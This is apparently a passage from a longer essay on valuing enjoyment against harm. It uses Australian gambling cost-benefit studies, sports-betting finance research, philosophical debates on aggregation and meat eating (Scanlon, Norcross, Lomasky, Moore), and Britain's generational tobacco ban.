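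According to the Productivity Commission's *Australia's Gambling Industries* (1999), 82% of Australian adults gambled in 1997–98, and gamblers lost A$11.3 billion. When asked why they gambled, 59% mentioned the dream of winning and 38% gave social reasons. The Commission thought that the industry exaggerated how many jobs it created, since people would otherwise have spent the money elsewhere and supported similar jobs there. The main benefit was enjoyment. But about 290,000 people, or 2.1% of adults, were problem gamblers, whose gambling was out of control or was damaging their lives. They lost about A$12,200 each a year, compared with less than A$650 for other gamblers, and accounted for a third of the industry's takings.

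### What gambling is worth to gamblers

The price of a bet is what the gambler can expect to lose on it. A gaming machine that pays back 90 cents of every dollar staked charges 10 cents. In an appendix to its 1999 report, the Productivity Commission assumes that demand is a straight line, which makes consumer surplus

S = L/2e

where L is what people lose in a year and e is the percentage by which they gamble less when the price rises by 1%. If they hardly cut back at all, e is small and S is large, because they seem to value gambling at far more than it costs them.

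Nobody had good figures for e, so the Commission tried both 0.8 and 1.3 for recreational gamblers. These gamblers lost an average of $644 a year, which gives an average surplus of about $400 if e is 0.8 and $250 if it is 1.3. The total surplus for all 11.2 million recreational gamblers was between $2.7 billion and $4.5 billion.

The same formula gives absurd results for problem gamblers, who would appear to benefit most from gambling. Under one of the Commission's assumptions, e is 0.3 for those with severe problems, who lost an average of $20,662 a year. Each would then have a surplus of about $34,000, although the average adult had only about $25,000 a year to spend. Correcting for income lowers the surplus to about $23,000, which is still nearly sixty times the recreational gambler's $400.

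The Productivity Commission thought these gamblers ignored the price because they could not stop. About 80% of problem gamblers in treatment wanted to give up entirely. The Commission therefore assumed that a problem gambler gets good value only from the first $1,500 or so that he loses each year, which is about what a regular recreational gambler loses. The rest of his gambling gives him some satisfaction, but less than it costs. This method resembles Cutler's use of less dependent smokers as a benchmark. By this measure, gambling left problem gamblers $2.7 billion a year worse off, or about $9,200 each, not counting divorces or depression.

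The estimated consumer surplus of recreational gamblers is also open to doubt. Dollery and Storer (2008), in *Assessing the impact of electronic gaming machines*, criticised the Commission's method, partly because consumer surplus is hard to define when many gamblers are poorly informed. On a popular machine called Black Rhinos, someone betting on one line would have to press the button 6.7 million times, and lose nearly $330,000, to have an even chance of getting five rhinos. A player who thinks they have a realistic chance of this is paying partly for a false hope. The Commission later accepted the point but thought it too difficult to adjust the figures.

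However, hope can be pleasant even when it is false, and some evidence of enjoyment does not depend on what people will pay. In *An Economic and Social Review of Gambling in Great Britain*, Forrest (2013) found signs of considerable benefits to responsible gamblers, both in consumer surplus and in their answers to a question about well-being. He also found that a minority made consistently flawed decisions.

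### Adding the taxes and subtracting the harm

The Commission counted another $4.3 billion of taxes, licence fees and contributions from clubs as a benefit. Recreational gamblers paid about two thirds of this and still thought gambling worth the price, so their share represents value from their enjoyment that went to the government. Problem gamblers paid the other third, and the public gained that money only at their expense.

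The Productivity Commission weighed these benefits against social costs of $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The largest was the distress of gamblers' families, at $756 million to $2.9 billion, followed by depression and suicidal behaviour ($502 million to $1.2 billion) and broken relationships ($417 million to $1.1 billion). Police, courts and prisons came to only $14 million. The Commission reduced its estimates to allow for people whose problems had other causes. It estimated that 35 to 60 completed suicides a year were linked to gambling, but did not put a monetary value on them.

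On the Commission's least favourable figures, gambling left Australians $1.2 billion a year worse off overall, and on its most favourable $4.3 billion better off, as the middle row of the table shows. The other rows use the Commission's figures but value problem gamblers' spending differently.

| How much problem gamblers get from their spending | Benefits before social costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|
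| As much as their demand suggests | $8.5 to $12.6 billion | +$2.9 to +$10.8 billion |
| Good value up to the recreational level, poor value beyond it | $4.4 to $6.1 billion | −$1.2 to +$4.3 billion |
| Nothing at all | $3.5 to $5.2 billion | −$2.1 to +$3.4 billion |

Taking problem gamblers' demand at face value adds at least $4 billion to the total. Assuming that they get some enjoyment from their spending, rather than none, changes the total by only about $0.9 billion.

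If gamblers are rational, as the top row assumes, the row's net result understates the case for gambling because it counts their own divorces and depression twice. *Benefits and Costs of Gambling*, a consultants' paper for the inquiry, objected that people treat such private costs as social costs that governments must correct. The Commission answered that this picture of gamblers "fails a basic reality check" because it does not match how they describe their problems or explain why some ask venues to keep them out.

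Two other economists, Blandy and Hawke (1999), thought the Commission had overstated the benefits of gambling. They reworked its draft figures for the politician Nick Xenophon and reduced the benefits to $5.0 billion, slightly less than the draft's high estimate of social costs, $5.2 billion. They doubted that problem gamblers who cut back to a normal level would respond to prices as recreational gamblers do.

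In its second inquiry, *Gambling* (2010), the Productivity Commission deliberately chose assumptions that understated the harm, to show that reducing it would still be worthwhile. It assumed that problem gamblers supplied only 25% of spending on gaming machines, although its best estimate was that about 95,000 problem gamblers supplied around 40%. With these assumptions, it estimated that gambling had a net benefit of $3.7 billion to $11.1 billion in 2008–09, which seems more favourable than the first inquiry's result. With average assumptions, the net benefit of all gambling fell to between $1.7 billion and $8.7 billion, and the result for gaming machines alone ranged from a net loss of $1.3 billion to a net benefit of $3.0 billion.

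### Sports betting and household finances

Since those inquiries, gamblers have become able to bet on their phones. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, 39 American states and the District of Columbia legalised sports betting, and more than 95% of the money bet there went through online services, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio used the credit reports of about 7 million people. States legalised betting at different times, so the researchers compared changes in states where it was legal with changes in states where it was not. Legal betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by only 0.7 points, but the average fell by about 12 points when a state that already had in-person betting allowed it online. Bankruptcies and late payments on credit cards and car loans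 also rose.

About 15% of American adults bet on sports online in a year, according to a survey reported by CBS News. If the whole 12-point fall came from them, their scores would have dropped by 80 points on average. That seems too large a drop for people who mostly bet modest sums, so the 12-point estimate may be too high.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a similar comparison in March 2026. *NY Fed Report Shows Dire Consequences Of Legal Sports Betting* (2026), from a campaign site, reports that the median credit score was one point lower three years after legalisation. The median is a poor measure here because it would hardly move if a tenth of the population went bankrupt. Among people who took up betting because it had become legal or easier to reach, the share who had fallen behind on a bill or debt rose by 10 percentage points. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Problems Jump After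 Betting Is Legalized, Fed Study Finds* (2026) adds that the share of people under 40 who were at least 90 days late on a credit card payment rose by 7.9%. Of the two studies, only the one by Hollenbeck and his colleagues found a significant increase in bankruptcy, and only from online betting, according to Michigan Public's *When legal sports betting surges, so do Americans' financial problems* (2026).

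A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026) reports an estimate that each extra dollar bet online reduces a household's net savings by 99 cents. Bookmakers often compare betting to other entertainment, but if people were betting instead of going to the cinema, their savings would stay the same. Among households with little saved, each extra dollar bet reduces net savings by $3.07, which suggests that they also borrow or spend more on other things. After legalisation, these households' credit card debt grew by $368 more per quarter than that of households with larger savings.

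A man with plenty of money may reasonably prefer watching a match with a $20 bet on it to having another $20 in the bank. These studies don't measure how much he enjoys it, so they can't show that legal betting does more harm than good. They show that betting costs the people who can least afford it more than the money they stake. *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (2025) reports similar research but makes no recommendations, arguing that there is "no value-neutral way" to weigh such different outcomes against each other.

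### Whether small pleasures can outweigh ruined lives

Adding up benefits and harms requires choosing a value for each and assuming that a total across different people means something. In 1999 there were about 38 recreational gamblers for every problem gambler. Together those 38 had a surplus of $9,400 to $15,200 a year. The problem gambler lost $9,200 more than he got back in enjoyment, and social costs added another $6,200 to $19,100. Even on the figures most favourable to gambling, the harm slightly exceeds the surplus, and the total is positive only because of the $14,700 in tax that the 39 gamblers paid.

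The Productivity Commission was uneasy about this sort of sum, noting that the benefits to each ordinary gambler are very small compared with what a problem gambler loses. Economists usually reply that if the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The Commission thought that cash compensation for a problem gambler "seems misplaced, even in principle". That view is reasonable, since a problem gambler might gamble the money away, and it would not repair a marriage that gambling had ended.

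The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known argument against such totals in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon imagines a worker named Jones who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty imagines that billions of people would miss the climax of the final. Most people think someone should rescue Jones however many are watching.

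Scanlon explains this by saying that we must be able to justify what we do to each person affected. Each viewer can object that she will miss part of a football match, while Jones can object that he will be in agony. His objection is much stronger, and she cannot strengthen hers by adding other viewers' disappointment. By the same reasoning, a recreational gambler's $400 surplus does not outweigh a problem gambler's debts and depression, whether 38 people or 38 million receive that surplus.

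In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating gives another reason to put harm first. Serious injuries prevent people from pursuing almost any of their aims, whereas most benefits help with only one or two. Bankruptcy and severe depression have much the same effect as a serious injury.

Gambling differs from the transmitter room case in two ways that strengthen the recreational gambler's claim. Problem gamblers at least chose to start, whereas Jones did nothing to cause his accident. And a viewer misses only part of one match, while a government ban on gambling machines might take away the best part of the week for a widow who plays them with friends every Thursday. Her complaint has some weight, but much less than that of someone who has lost his house.

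The main difficulty for Scanlon is that the number of people affected sometimes seems to matter. If a rescuer can save either one person or five, each of the six has an equally strong complaint, but most people would save the five. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that Scanlon's solution fails, and defends a view on which numbers count when one life is weighed against many lives but not when it is weighed against many headaches. On a view like this, the interests of the widow and her friends could not together outweigh one gambler's ruin. They might outweigh a milder problem, such as guilt and arguments at home, if it is close enough in seriousness to what the widow and her friends would lose.

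In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now says that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others. That doesn't settle what to do about Jones, since someone can believe in rescuing him without accepting the theory.

### Norcross's argument from risk

Alastair Norcross thinks that nearly everyone already accepts trades between deaths and small benefits. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues roughly as follows:

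1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they all have a moderate headache for a day.
3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have a headache for a day.

The first premise is plausible because about five of the five million would die. The second also seems plausible because people with headaches drive to the chemist for painkillers. If both are true and "better than" is transitive, the conclusion follows.

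Speed limits seem to show that governments reason this way too. Suppose a lower motorway limit would save one life a year and make ten million journeys two minutes longer. Few people think a government must lower the limit, and then keep lowering it until no more lives could be saved. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) use speed limits in this way, alongside an argument that moves from deaths to headaches through a series of slightly lesser harms, such as broken and sprained ankles. At each step, a larger number of the lesser harms is worse than a smaller number of the greater ones, so enough headaches must be worse than a death.

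One could reject the argument by denying that "better than" is transitive. Warren Quinn's self-torturer accepts one tiny increase in pain after another, each for a large payment, until he would give back all the money to be free of the pain. A problem gambler may go wrong in a similar way, since no single bet ruins him. But without transitivity, there may be situations in which every option is worse than some other, so that no choice is right.

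A more common reply is that each motorist gets the benefit of faster journeys and bears a very small risk, so a government can justify the speed limit to every one of them in advance. But nobody can justify the broadcast to Jones, who is already suffering and gets nothing in return. On this view, Norcross's first premise is false, at least as a claim about what people may do to each other, because imposing a minute risk on five million people may be easier to justify than letting one known person die.

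One problem with this reply is that if only the risk to each person counts, a policy that is certain to kill several strangers can be less objectionable than one that would cripple a man we can name, simply because we do not yet know who will die. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen thinks that judging policies only by people's prospects, or only by what eventually happens, gives unacceptable results. He proposes considering both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

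### Gambling as a risk people might accept

If gambling were like driving, one could defend it by showing that each person could expect to benefit from it beforehand. In 1999, about 1 in 39 Australian gamblers was a problem gambler. On the Commission's figures, someone who knew only that he was about to become a gambler could expect to lose between $3 and $480 a year, counting his family's distress as his own. If the government returned an equal share of the tax to every gambler, his expected result would range from a loss of about $110 to a gain of about $370. He might therefore accept the risk, but he would have much less reason to do so than a motorist has.

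A gambler's prospects depend heavily on what he plays. According to the Productivity Commission, recreational players got a surplus of at least $427 million from lotteries, while problem gamblers lost only $27 million more than their tickets were worth to them. The benefit of lotteries therefore far exceeded the harm by this measure. Gaming machines gave recreational players a surplus of between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, but problem gamblers lost nearly $2.2 billion. About 15% of people who regularly gambled on something other than lotteries had a gambling problem.

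The defence also depends on nobody knowing who will come to harm. A bookmaker with a betting app can see when a customer deposits more every week, bets through the night and tries to win back his losses. Once his account shows this, his position is closer to Jones's than to that of an anonymous person sharing a risk with many others. Unlike in Jones's case, the company profits from letting him continue.

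### Whether loss limits avoid the choice

A government may be able to protect problem gamblers without banning gambling or much affecting anyone else. In 2010 the Productivity Commission recommended that gambling machines accept no more than $20 at a time, when some accepted up to $10,000. It also recommended lowering the maximum bet from $5 or $10 per button push to about $1. Under the limits at the time, a player could easily lose $1,500 in an hour. Recreational gamblers mostly play slowly and for small stakes, so many would hardly notice the change.

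The Commission also wanted players to be able to set binding limits on their losses. Everyone would start with a safe limit but could choose a different one, or none. Like the smokers who tore up dollar bills, a gambler could decide in advance, in this case how much he would be able to lose.

People who add up everyone's gains and losses and people who compare individual complaints can agree on moderate measures like these, because one player loses a little excitement while another keeps his house. The Commission estimated that reducing the harm by a tenth would be worth at least $470 million a year. About 12 million Australians gambled, so leaving aside lost tax revenue, a measure that achieved this would be worthwhile in total if each gambler lost less than about $40 worth of enjoyment a year.

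Stricter measures revive the disagreement. If limits are voluntary, a gambler in serious trouble may choose not to set one. A compulsory limit that stops him will also stop a rich enthusiast who can afford to lose. A limit on one betting app does little if a gambler can open an account with another. Effective limits also reduce venues' income, because so much of it comes from problem gamblers. Some clubs may then close or charge their other members more. Those members would lose something they enjoyed, though people who could not stop gambling had paid for part of it.

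The Commission would accept greater losses to recreational gamblers if the reduction in harm made up for them. A follower of Scanlon might keep tightening the limits even after the total loss of enjoyment exceeded the harm prevented, and stop only when some individual gambler had a complaint as serious as that of the person being protected.

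## Meat: enjoyment for the eater and harm to animals

Unlike problem gamblers, farm animals never chose to take part in meat production, and they get none of the enjoyment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, people kill billions of pigs and tens of billions of chickens each year.

Some people need meat because they have little else to eat, but most people in rich countries could stay healthy without it. *The Case Against Meat* (Bramble, 2016) cites the American Dietetic Association's view that vegetarian diets are healthful and nutritionally adequate. For a well-fed person who lives near a good supermarket, the main benefit of meat is its taste, and the question is how much that pleasure is worth given the harm to the animal.

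### Fred's basement

In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) imagines a man named Fred who keeps twenty-six puppies in tiny cages in his basement. He mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers each one at twenty-six weeks. At his trial, he explains that a car accident damaged the gland that produces cocoamone, an imaginary hormone, and that chocolate tastes bland without it. Puppies produce cocoamone only after long and severe suffering, and one puppy yields enough for a week. Fred gets no pleasure from their pain and would gladly use a painless method if one existed. He admits that he would be just as healthy without chocolate.

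Hardly anyone would acquit him. Norcross thinks that people who condemn Fred should also condemn most buying of meat. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to torture puppies for the sake of a taste.
2. People who buy factory-farmed meat, knowing how the animals live, support severe suffering for the sake of a taste.
3. No difference between the two cases makes one wrong and the other acceptable.
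4. So it is wrong for people who know how the animals live to buy factory-farmed meat.

The third premise needs the most defence. Norcross quickly dismisses some differences between Fred and people who buy meat. He argues that Fred would be no better if he paid someone else to torture the puppies, and that ignorance excuses some shoppers but not anyone who has read the argument.

Norcross reports that some people reverse the argument, concluding that because buying factory-farmed meat is fine, torturing puppies for chocolate must be fine too. He calls this reply "the Texan's modus tollens". Those who give it describe their own reluctance to torture puppies as mere sentiment. Logic alone cannot determine which version of the argument to accept. But most people who are sure that buying meat is acceptable also like eating it, and they gain nothing by condemning Fred, so their judgement of Fred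 is less likely to be self-serving.

Even if the argument succeeds, meat eaters may be less to blame than Fred. In *Meat Eating and Responsibility*, Abbate points out that meat eaters act from habit and under social pressure, while a puppy torturer defies the customs of everyone around him. She concludes that the average consumer is not blameworthy, but is partly responsible for the harm and should feel remorse.

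A puppy suffers for six months to give Fred one week of chocolate, so anyone who counted his enjoyment in full would probably still condemn him. The argument therefore does not depend on his pleasure being worthless.

### Whether animals matter less

Norcross doubts that any relevant trait makes puppies matter more than chickens or pigs, though many people would say they do. Pigs may well be as rational as puppies, he argues, and Fred would be no better if he had picked stupid and disloyal puppies. People do feel more sympathy for puppies, but sympathy varies from place to place. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested about how South Koreans treated dogs and cats raised for food, but not about English farms.

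A more serious reply is that humans matter more than any animal because they can reason about right and wrong. Norcross answers that infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot do this either, and nobody thinks we may farm them. The philosopher Carl Cohen had already replied that these people still belong to a kind of being that can normally reason this way. Norcross compares this to a trial of five men in the afterlife, where the judge sends the innocent Gandhi to hell because the other four are guilty and guilt is therefore normal for the group.

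Norcross's main objection is that a being needs the ability to reason morally only to have duties, which is why nobody seriously blames a dog. An animal without that ability can still suffer, and he sees no reason why its suffering should matter less because it has no duties.

Someone could still hold that animals matter, but less than people do, which DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism*, calls a two-tier theory. Whether this view justifies eating meat depends on how much less animals matter. As a rough illustration, a factory-farmed chicken lives for six weeks, or about 670 waking hours, and provides six portions that each take twenty minutes to eat. Suppose the bird is miserable throughout, and its misery is as intense as the extra pleasure people get from eating chicken instead of a good vegetarian meal. The two hours of extra pleasure would outweigh the misery only if an hour of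 the chicken's misery mattered less than about 1/335 as much as an hour of the eater's pleasure. A steer lives longer than a chicken but provides far more meals, so beef would be easier to justify this way.

Michael Huemer argues in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* that if animal pain is even a little bad, there is so much of it that it must be among the world's greatest problems. Replying in Cato Unbound's *The Conscience of an Omnivore* (2020), Aeon Skoble objects that Huemer, like Bentham, adds up pains as if they did not differ in quality. But a critic of meat does not have to add up pains across animals. If animals can have complaints, Scanlon's method of comparing complaints one at a time favours the chicken, whose six weeks in a shed are much worse than any loss to a single diner from giving up chicken.

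### Whether one shopper makes a difference

A shopper might agree that Fred acts wrongly but object that he could save the puppies by stopping, whereas no farmer will notice if she stops buying chicken. Norcross gives two answers to this objection.

In the first, a visitor to Alabama orders a chocolate mousse and finds it the best she has ever tasted. Her friend then tells her that the coffee served with it contained cocoamone from tortured puppies. Cocoamone is now the state's leading industry, far too large to respond to one customer, so he suggests they may as well enjoy another. Norcross thinks no decent person would order one.

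The second answer is that a single shopper does make a difference on average. Suppose that the industry breeds fewer chickens only each time another 10,000 people give them up. Each of them used to eat 25 a year, so it then breeds 250,000 fewer. If a shopper has a one in 10,000 chance of being the person who triggers the cut, the expected number of chickens she spares each year is

(1/10,000) × 250,000 = 25

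which is as many as she would have eaten. The 10,000 is a guess, but it cancels out. If the industry responded only to every million people, her chance would be a hundred times smaller and the cut a hundred times larger. Norcross adds that even if she does not trigger a cut herself, she brings the next one closer, and she may persuade other people to join her.

The calculation assumes that she has no idea how close the next cut is. If she had good reason to think it was a long way off, her expected effect would be smaller. The calculation still seems the better answer for a utilitarian to give. If ordering the second mousse harmed no puppy, now or later, a utilitarian would have little reason to refuse the pleasure it would bring. People who would refuse the mousse anyway must object to something else, such as taking part in a cruel practice or enjoying what it produces.

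### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Fred needs his puppies to suffer because their suffering produces the hormone, whereas a chicken farmer would make as much money from birds that felt nothing. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally.

Norcross changes the story so that Fred no longer needs the suffering. The hormone now comes from a chemical reaction that occurs only when someone forces drain cleaner down the throat of a conscious puppy. The puppy's agony is now a side effect, but Fred is no better than before. A defender of the doctrine might answer that Fred still intends to injure the puppy, even if he doesn't intend to cause it pain. But farmers also intend to confine their animals and to cut off tails or beaks, so this answer would not clearly excuse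 them.

The doctrine also permits a foreseen harm only if the good outweighs it. Norcross thinks the pleasure of eating meat obviously does not outweigh the harm to animals. The philosopher Loren Lomasky disagrees.

### Lomasky's defence of meat

In *Is It Wrong to Eat Animals?*, Lomasky (2014) argues that critics of meat underestimate the good it does people and overestimate the harm it does animals. Bramble quotes his claim that the pleasures of meat offer goods "comparable qualitatively and quantitatively to those held forth by the arts". As evidence, Lomasky points out that people worldwide eat more meat as they grow richer, and that nearly all the great cuisines make it the centre of a fine meal. Many religions have rules about which animals people may eat and how to slaughter them, which he takes as a sign of how important meat is to living well.

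Like Barnhill and her colleagues, Lomasky thinks food matters for more than its taste. He admits that cooks almost never get a Thanksgiving turkey quite right, because the white meat dries out before the dark meat is done. If flavour were all that mattered, they would cut the bird up and roast the parts separately. They roast it whole because a large bird on the table gives the guests a sense of security and good fortune. Lomasky says that the soy and wheat substitute cooks more evenly but is barely worth eating and is "even less successful as a symbol of plenty".

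Gill (2014) replies in *On Eating Animals* that food can enrich a life even if it includes no meat. Bramble doubts Lomasky's evidence, because strong desires are a good guide to people's interests only if people would still have them when fully informed. Bramble thinks most people would lose the desire for meat if they vividly understood how farms and slaughterhouses work. That may be true, but their disgust would not show that meat had done them no good before. Watching surgery would also disgust many people, even though surgery does people a great deal of good.

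Bramble nevertheless accepts much of Lomasky's conclusion. With present technology, no vegetarian food gives quite the same pleasure as meat, and people who gave it up would suffer a real and significant loss. Bramble offers three reasons to think that they might lose little or nothing overall:

- Families could adapt old dishes and start new traditions.
- Society could spend the resources that now go into producing meat on things like health and education.
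- Eating meat may cause distress that people do not notice, as they may not notice a whining refrigerator until it stops.

The first two are plausible, though a family that changes its Thanksgiving dinner may wait a long time before the new one means as much. Bramble admits that the third is speculative. Some people say they felt great relief after giving up meat, but they were probably the people most troubled by eating it.

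Comparing meat with the arts also draws attention to the best meals, but most meat is more like a chicken sandwich at a desk than a Thanksgiving turkey. A family could give up the sandwiches and keep the turkey. Bramble holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes. On that view, a person's five-hundredth identical sandwich would be worthless to them, and so would the woman's five-hundredth evening cigarette. This seems too strong, since a person can look forward to the same breakfast for years, but repetition may well make a pleasure less valuable.

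Even if meat were as valuable as the arts, that might not justify the suffering. If painters could get a beautiful blue only by torturing puppies, few people would let them, however good the paintings. So Lomasky's argument also depends on his claim that critics exaggerate the harm. He accepts that some factory farming is brutal, but thinks that much of it gives animals lives that are good on balance. He suspects that campaigners' videos show the worst farms. If he is right, the chicken in the calculation above has no net suffering for the eater's pleasure to outweigh.

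He also thinks that farm animals benefit because they would not otherwise have lived. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen had joked that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Gill answers that it would be better for factory-farmed animals never to have been born. Bramble denies that existing can be better for an animal than not existing, because an animal that never exists has no level of well-being to compare. On this view, farm animals are harmed when, once they exist, their lives are worse or shorter than they could have been. Even a happy free-range cow, if it is slaughtered, loses the later pleasures of watching the seasons change or its calves grow up.

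Gill and Lomasky disagree partly about facts, and the answer may differ between a grazing cow and a caged hen. But breeding an animal because people want to eat it does not by itself make its treatment acceptable. Similarly, if Fred bred all his own puppies, they would exist only because he liked chocolate, but people would not judge him more favorably for that reason.

### Whether pleasure from harm counts at all

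Philosophers have taken three positions on pleasure that comes from another's harm: it counts in full, it counts for nothing, or it makes things worse. They have mostly discussed people who enjoy cruelty. Suppose that a torturer causes a victim 100 units of pain, and that each spectator gets one unit of pleasure from watching. The table shows the total value on each view. The last row assumes that each unit of pleasure lowers the total by one unit.

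| How the spectators' pleasure counts | 60 spectators | 200 spectators |
|---|---|---|
| In full | −40 | +100 |
| For nothing | −100 | −100 |
| As a further evil | −160 | −300 |

Bentham held the first view, even about malicious pleasures. J. J. C. Smart defends it in *Utilitarianism For and Against* by imagining a universe with only one conscious being, who is delighted by his false belief that others are in torment. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the imagined torment, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody he can hurt. Smart admits that he finds the case repugnant, but he attributes this to the harm that real sadists do. He compares it to the way we would find cheese repugnant if we had been given an electric shock whenever we ate it as children.

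A utilitarian can therefore count the pleasure of meat in full and still oppose eating it. *Consequentialism, Animal Ethics, and the Value of Valuing* quotes Peter Singer as writing, "I am a vegetarian because I am a utilitarian". He thought people could prevent great suffering by giving up something much less important. But on this view enough pleasure could always outweigh the suffering, as it does with the 200 spectators in the table, an objection to hedonistic utilitarianism that Lomasky mentions. Norcross, who accepts that enough headaches can be worse than a death, would presumably have to approve of Fred's methods if one puppy could supply billions of chocolate lovers. Tom Regan avoided this result because, as *Veganism, (Almost) Harm-Free Animal Flesh, and Nonmaleficence* explains, he held that animals have a right not to be treated as a resource, so he did not need to weigh the pleasure.

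The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian but took the second view. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he measures the good of society by the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, but he excludes antisocial ones, namely "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that utilitarians care about other people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing". On Harsanyi's view, a sadist's getting what he wants gives no one else a reason to help him, even if it is good for him by his own standards.

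Immanuel Kant similarly held, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that happiness is not good without qualification, and that an impartial observer could not approve of the unbroken prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. But DeGrazia notes that Kantian ethics gives animals no moral status of their own. A traditional Kantian can therefore object that a man like Fred may become cruel to people, but not that he wrongs the puppies.

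G. E. Moore thought that enjoying cruelty makes things worse. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he says that a universe containing only cruel minds would be worse than no universe at all. He argues that we are not just disapproving of the victims' pain, because things get worse if the delight increases while the pain stays the same. He also thinks that the cruelty is just as odious if the pain is imaginary, a claim that Smart's example of the deluded sadist is meant to refute.

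Moore had praised a similar theory in *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), his review of a book by the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano. For Brentano, calling something good means that it is right to love it or take pleasure in it, and calling it bad means that it is right to hate it. Pain is bad, so a person who delights in it has the wrong attitude. Brentano thought that love of the bad is itself bad, and he wrote that we rightly prefer joy to sadness, except when it is joy in what is bad.

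These views differ even when nobody suffers. Suppose that a sadist who would never hurt anyone watches films of actors pretending to be in agony, and believes the agony is real. Smart would say that he is better off watching them than being bored, and that this makes the world slightly better. Harsanyi would give no weight to his wish to see people suffer. Moore would prefer him to be bored. Smart's explanation of our disgust is plausible, but it doesn't show that the disgust is mistaken, since cruelty may be both dangerous and bad in itself. We can also agree with Moore that the man's delight is vile and still think it is good for him, like the coward's relief in Plato's *Gorgias*.

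### Delight in suffering and pleasure that suffering causes

Neither Fred nor someone who likes bacon is a sadist. One test is whether a person would enjoy the thing just as much if nobody had suffered for it. Fred would be delighted with synthetic cocoamone, and most people would be glad to eat bacon that tasted the same but didn't come from a pig. A sadist would be disappointed to learn that his victims had only pretended to suffer. Some cases are mixed, such as a man at a dogfight who may enjoy the excitement, the betting or the blood, and may not know which he would miss if it were gone.

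Moore's and Harsanyi's arguments apply only to delight in suffering, so neither gives a reason to count the pleasure of eating meat for nothing. For Moore, cruelty requires enjoying another's pain, and people who eat bacon are enjoying a taste. Harsanyi excludes hostile attitudes, but few meat eaters are hostile to pigs. Moore would still have grounds to oppose factory farming, because he thought intense pain is a great evil while pleasure on its own has at most a slight value.

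A critic of meat could try to extend Harsanyi's exclusion to all pleasure that depends on harming others, but would first have to show that buying meat is wrong. In a footnote, Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need to respect only people's legitimate interests but never gave a clear test of which those are. A thief's interest in keeping a stolen bicycle seems illegitimate because stealing it was wrong. By the same reasoning, an interest in cheap chicken would be illegitimate if buying it were wrong. The critic therefore cannot use the dismissal of the pleasure as part of the argument that buying it is wrong.

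It also seems unlikely that a meal's value to the person eating it depends on where it came from. If two steaks taste exactly alike, one from a factory farm and one grown from cells in a laboratory, a diner who doesn't know which she has will enjoy either equally. If only the lab-grown steak did her good, she couldn't tell whether her own dinner had benefited her without learning where the meat came from. A simpler view is that both steaks benefit her equally, but producing the factory-farmed one harmed an animal.

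A government that restricted factory farming to protect animals would take a pleasure away from people who like meat, even if the restriction were fully justified. It would have a reason to help them keep as much of that pleasure as possible, for instance by funding research into better substitutes. If Moore is right, it would have no such reason to help sadists find substitutes, though it might if Smart is right.

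## The British generational tobacco ban: enjoyment that people will never have known

Unlike a ban on factory farming, the British plan to end smoking is designed not to take a pleasure from people who already have it. Under the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*, from 1 January 2027 shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, while everyone born earlier may go on buying it for life. If the law works, most of the people it restricts will never have smoked, so it is harder to say what they lose than what a smoker loses by having to quit.

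### What the law does

In *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 becomes law*, Hart (2026) notes that a person born on New Year's Day 2009 will be the first British adult who can never legally buy a cigarette. The ban covers all tobacco, including cigars and shisha, as well as herbal cigarettes and cigarette papers. Smoking itself remains legal, but in England and Wales it is an offence for a shopkeeper to sell these products to anyone born on or after that date, or for an adult to buy tobacco for them.

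Adults of every generation may still buy vapes. The government left vapes out of the ban because they contain no tobacco and many smokers use them to quit. It also decided against a total ban on tobacco sales, because it had promised not to stop adults who already smoke.

New Zealand passed a law with the same cut-off date, but a new government repealed it in 2024, before it took effect. The Maldives introduced a similar ban in November 2025 for anyone born on or after 1 January 2007.

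### Whether the government counted lost enjoyment

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (March 2024), published for an earlier version of the bill, lists costs as small as £200,000 for new shop signs but has no line for the enjoyment that would-be smokers will miss. The table shows its main estimates for the United Kingdom from 2027 to 2056, in 2027 prices.

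| Effect | Estimate | Included in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | +£24.6 billion | Yes |
| Lower costs of health and social care | +£5.2 billion | Yes |
| Fewer fires | +£1.0 billion | Yes |
| Deaths avoided | +£0.5 billion | Yes |
| Lost profits of shops and wholesalers | −£2.8 billion | Yes |
| Age checks, training, signs and publicity | −£0.1 billion | Yes |
| Lost tobacco duty | −£26.1 billion | No |

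The items in the total add up to a net benefit of about £28.4 billion. The department emphasises that most smokers want to quit and wish they had never started. As with the American offsets, this is a reason to count less enjoyment, but not to leave it out entirely.

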